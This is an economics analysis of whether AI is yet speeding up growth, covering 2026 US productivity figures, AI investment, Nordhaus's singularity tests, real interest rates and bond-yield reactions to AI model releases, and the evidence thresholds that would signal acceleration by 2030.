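Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Single quarters are very noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9%, when the gain over the whole year was 1.9%. In September 2026 the Bureau put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, then raised it to 2.1% two months later.

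A report in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), gives revised annual US productivity growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth slowed while AI improved. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, which began in late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain the whole improvement, because the cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out.

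Total output shows no boom either. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.6% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 forecast world growth of 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, close to the average since 1900.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the computers prove useful. Using AI adds to GDP only if firms produce more with the workers and equipment they have.

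Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. The increase is about 1% of American GDP, but it adds less than that to American growth because the companies also build abroad and statisticians subtract imported chips when calculating GDP. The spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so another $725 billion in 2027 would add nothing to that year's growth.

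Labour productivity can rise just because workers have more equipment and so produce more per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the effect of extra equipment, so it better measures what firms gain by using AI.

Evidence from firms shows that AI use is widespread but shallow. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in the Census Bureau's survey, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, every firm would be using AI in about 13 years. But a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, so the 22% figure is an upper limit on how much work has changed.

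AI has changed programming more than any other kind of work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, downloads did not rise to match. The weak-link model predicts this gap, because finished software also needs design, testing and decisions about what to build.

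The study can't be used to determine how severe the weak links are, though, because its results fit different values of the elasticity of substitution (σ). In the formula for two tasks, a 180% increase in coding and a 30% increase in output imply that coding has a weight of about one half if σ is 0.3, and about one quarter if σ is 1. Unlimited coding would then raise output to only about a third above its pre-AI level if σ is 0.3, but would raise it without limit if σ is 1.

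### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), a paper that had circulated since 2015. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which is a lower threshold than explosive growth and does not involve infinite output.

The tests come from a model in which computers and software can substitute for workers. Labour is fixed, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and σ between labour and capital is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital improves. Growth passes 20% a year when that share passes 80%, and becomes extremely high after about 70 years. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Output stays finite at every date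 because it grows doubly exponentially, like Ord's A log A.

The results below come from the 2015 draft, Nordhaus (2015), which has seven tests.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Reason | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on fast-improving goods | Cheap goods replace expensive ones if they are good substitutes | No | None |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Fast-improving capital does more of the work | No: 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with no rise after 1990 | None |
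| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Firms replace workers with capital | Yes: up 0.47 points a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Computing makes up more of all capital | No: the yearly fall shrank from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | None |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Its quality rises rapidly | No: it grew more slowly | None |
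| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | It improves fastest | Yes, slowly: intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | More than 100 years away |
| Wages accelerate | Each worker has far more effective capital | No: growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | None |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Several of his tests now have newer figures, and the results have changed less than one might expect after a decade of progress in AI.

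Productivity growth is higher than when he wrote, but it is not accelerating. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the wage test still fails. Computing's share of value added has not risen sharply either. It has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985, according to a chart Jones presented in May 2026.

Capital's share has moved the most. Labour received 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune, leaving 47.0%, counted here as capital's share. If that rises by 0.42 points a year, the trend Nordhaus found for this sector after 2000, it will reach 80% in about 2105. That date has hardly changed. But labour's share was 53.7% in the first quarter, and if it kept falling that fast, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2050. Two quarters are far too few to establish a trend, and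 the statistical agency revised its data in between.

The rise in capital's share is also weaker evidence than it looks. At the start of a simulation like Nordhaus's, with a capital share of 40% and effective capital growing by 13% a year, capital's share would rise by about 0.6 percentage points a year, which is close to the trend he found. But output would already be growing by about 5% a year, and actual output is not growing that fast. The share has probably risen for other reasons, and Nordhaus suspected that housing and measurement errors explained part of the rise.

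In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, a commenter complained that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The commenter still took slow productivity growth as evidence against a singularity soon, and put the chance of one by 2100 somewhat below 50% on economic arguments alone. This seems a fair use of the tests, because extrapolating past data in a straight line can show that a singularity isn't imminent but can't predict the date of a process that is supposed to accelerate.

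### What interest rates should do

If investors expect very fast growth, interest rates should rise before the growth arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test in a forum post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, borrowers must offer more to attract lenders, which pushes up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth might raise them while the risk of extinction would lower them.

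The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (not the returns to research), ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now rather than later, g is expected consumption growth, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. With a ρ of 1% and a γ of 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong.

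They backed the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. As they acknowledge, the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so there are few independent observations. None of the countries came near 30% growth. They used studies of individuals to support the link between the risk of death and saving. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

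The formula assumes that investors know what growth will be. They might instead see explosive growth as one of several possibilities, which would weaken the test considerably. A bond pays the same amount in every future, but the money matters much less to people who have become eleven times richer. Its price therefore depends mostly on the futures in which growth stays slow. The next table applies the same γ and ρ to a 30-year bond, assuming that growth is 2% a year except for a possible explosion in the last ten years.

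| Chance of 30% growth in years 21 to 30 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 100% | 8 points |

An earlier explosion would not change the second row much. A 20% chance can add at most about 0.75 points to a 30-year rate, however early or large the explosion is, because the bond keeps its full value in the other 80% of cases. The limit for a ten-year bond is 2.2 points. Interest rates are therefore good evidence of whether investors are nearly certain of an explosion or expect one within a few years, but poor evidence of whether they see a 20% chance of one by the 2050s.

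The 30-year real rate has risen since the paper was written. Halperin put it at 2.75% on 31 March 2026 in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. If AI were the only reason for the rise since 2022, the calculation above would imply about a one-in-three chance of an explosion. But Halperin attributes most of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy, and thinks borrowing to build data centres probably adds to it.

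Halperin concludes only that investors don't expect growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. He says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% instead of 2% or 3%. He also co-authored the model in which research in different fields speeds up further research, and he still considers rapid acceleration possible in the long run.

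### Objections to the interest-rate test

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of what people already buy, or things that no amount of money buys today. Someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a good reason to save for it, and such saving would push interest rates down.

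Who gets the gains from AI also matters for interest rates. Chow and his co-authors argued that rates would rise even if only a small elite became rich, because the elite would want to spend now and asset prices roughly reflect investors in proportion to their wealth. The economist Caleb Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Owners of risky assets gain the most, and everyone else has reason to want safe bonds.

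Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gave a very different answer. In it, people expect AI labour to go to whoever is wealthy when it arrives, and their competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. So a low interest rate is evidence against expected growth only if we know how investors expect the gains from AI to be divided.

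### Bond markets and new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates change when new AI models come out, rather than the level of rates. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If good news about AI raises expected growth, the simple theory predicts that yields (the interest rates on bonds already trading) will rise.

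At some maturities, yields on American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks after an AI model's release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years.

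They also classified each release as good or bad news for AI progress, based on whether the forecast date for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus moved earlier or later around the release. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 good-news releases.

In the simplest model, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Faster AI progress would be a strange reason to expect slower growth, so Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's. Rich households might save much of what they gain from AI and so bid up the price of safe bonds. AI might also improve the government's finances, which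 would make its debt safer. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An earlier version of the study, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) concluded that they do not, but Andrews and Farboodi now argue that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because even bonds with no direct connection to AI respond to it.

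Both readings depend heavily on 30 events. Each event window lasts about 60 trading days, so the windows overlap, totalling roughly 1,800 days in a period that had fewer than 800. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases. The result keeps its direction when they drop any three dates, but it sometimes loses statistical significance. If every release had permanently lowered long-term rates by 0.1 percentage points, thirty of them would have lowered rates by three points, but the 30-year real rate was more than a point higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2022. Either other forces more than offset the releases or much of the effect was temporary.

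### What economists expect

In surveys, economists mostly predict that growth will accelerate modestly at best. In 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how progress in AI would affect global growth over the next decade. Chow and colleagues report that 64% chose "increase (to 4-6%)" and 36% chose "remain unchanged". The wording probably inflated the first figure, because anyone who expected growth of 3.5% had no accurate option, and many of those who chose an increase commented that they expected a smaller one.

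Another survey they cite asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median AI researcher gave a date before 2050, and the median economist gave one after 2070. Here too, the answers changed with the question's wording. Growth forecasts therefore combine disagreement about when such AI will exist with disagreement about what it will do to the economy. Only a question that tells respondents to assume the AI exists can separate the two.

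### How much slow growth can tell us

GDP might miss some of AI's benefits. If a family replaces a $50 weekly lesson with a free chatbot that teaches just as well, GDP falls by $50 a week even though the family is better off. If the family spends the $50 on something else, GDP recovers but still leaves out the free lesson. Hidden investment, the subject of the productivity J-curve, can also delay measured gains. But neither problem could hide growth of 30% a year for long. After a decade, the economy would produce 14 times as much, and people would notice the extra houses, medicines and machines even if statisticians priced them badly. Nordhaus designed his tests partly to avoid mismeasurement, since capital's share of income and computing's share of capital don't depend on measuring quality correctly.

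Small changes in growth are much harder to detect than large ones. If productivity growth is typically about one percentage point above or below its average each year, confirming a lasting rise of 0.3 points by the usual standard of two standard errors would take more than 40 years. A lasting rise of three points would stand out within a year or two. Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030 add about 0.3, 1.3 and 4.7 points a year to GDP growth. By 2030 the data should easily confirm or rule out the extreme scenario, but probably can't distinguish the modest one from no effect.

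Slow growth today is weak evidence about later decades. Someone who sees a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100, equally likely to begin in any year from 2027, should lower that estimate only to 49% if it hasn't begun by the end of 2030. Someone who also starts at 50%, but with a 25% chance that it begins by the end of 2030, should drop to 33%. Ordinary growth counts heavily against forecasts of an early boom, such as GATE's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027.

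The next table lists readings that would be strong evidence of acceleration if they appeared by 2030 and lasted at least two years, unless they reflected a rebound from a recession. The thresholds are judgements.

| Sign | Strong evidence of acceleration | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | Grows more than 5% a year | More than twice the average since 2019 |
| World output | Grows more than 6% a year | Faster than in any past doubling of the world economy |
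| Capital's share of US nonfarm business income | Above 55% | Requires at least four times the rise Nordhaus found |
| Computing's share of US value added | Above 4.5% | Higher than at any time since 1985 |
| Long-term real interest rate | Above 5% | Higher than any real rate in Chow and colleagues' data |

The first two signs would be the most convincing, because the other three could have causes other than AI. Capital's share could rise because firms gain more power over prices and wages, and interest rates could rise because governments borrow more. Computing's share could pass 4.5% during an investment boom that later collapses. If all five signs appeared together, they would be very hard to explain without a large effect from AI.

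Evidence against explosive growth would have to come from an economy where capable AI is already widely used. Suppose that by 2030 AI can do most remote work more cheaply than people, most firms use it for much of that work, and output per hour is still growing by 2% a year. Models of fast, broad automation would then have failed under the conditions they were built for, and the most likely explanation would be a low σ. If AI still can't do most remote work by then, or few firms have adopted it, another four years of 2% growth would be very little evidence against those models.
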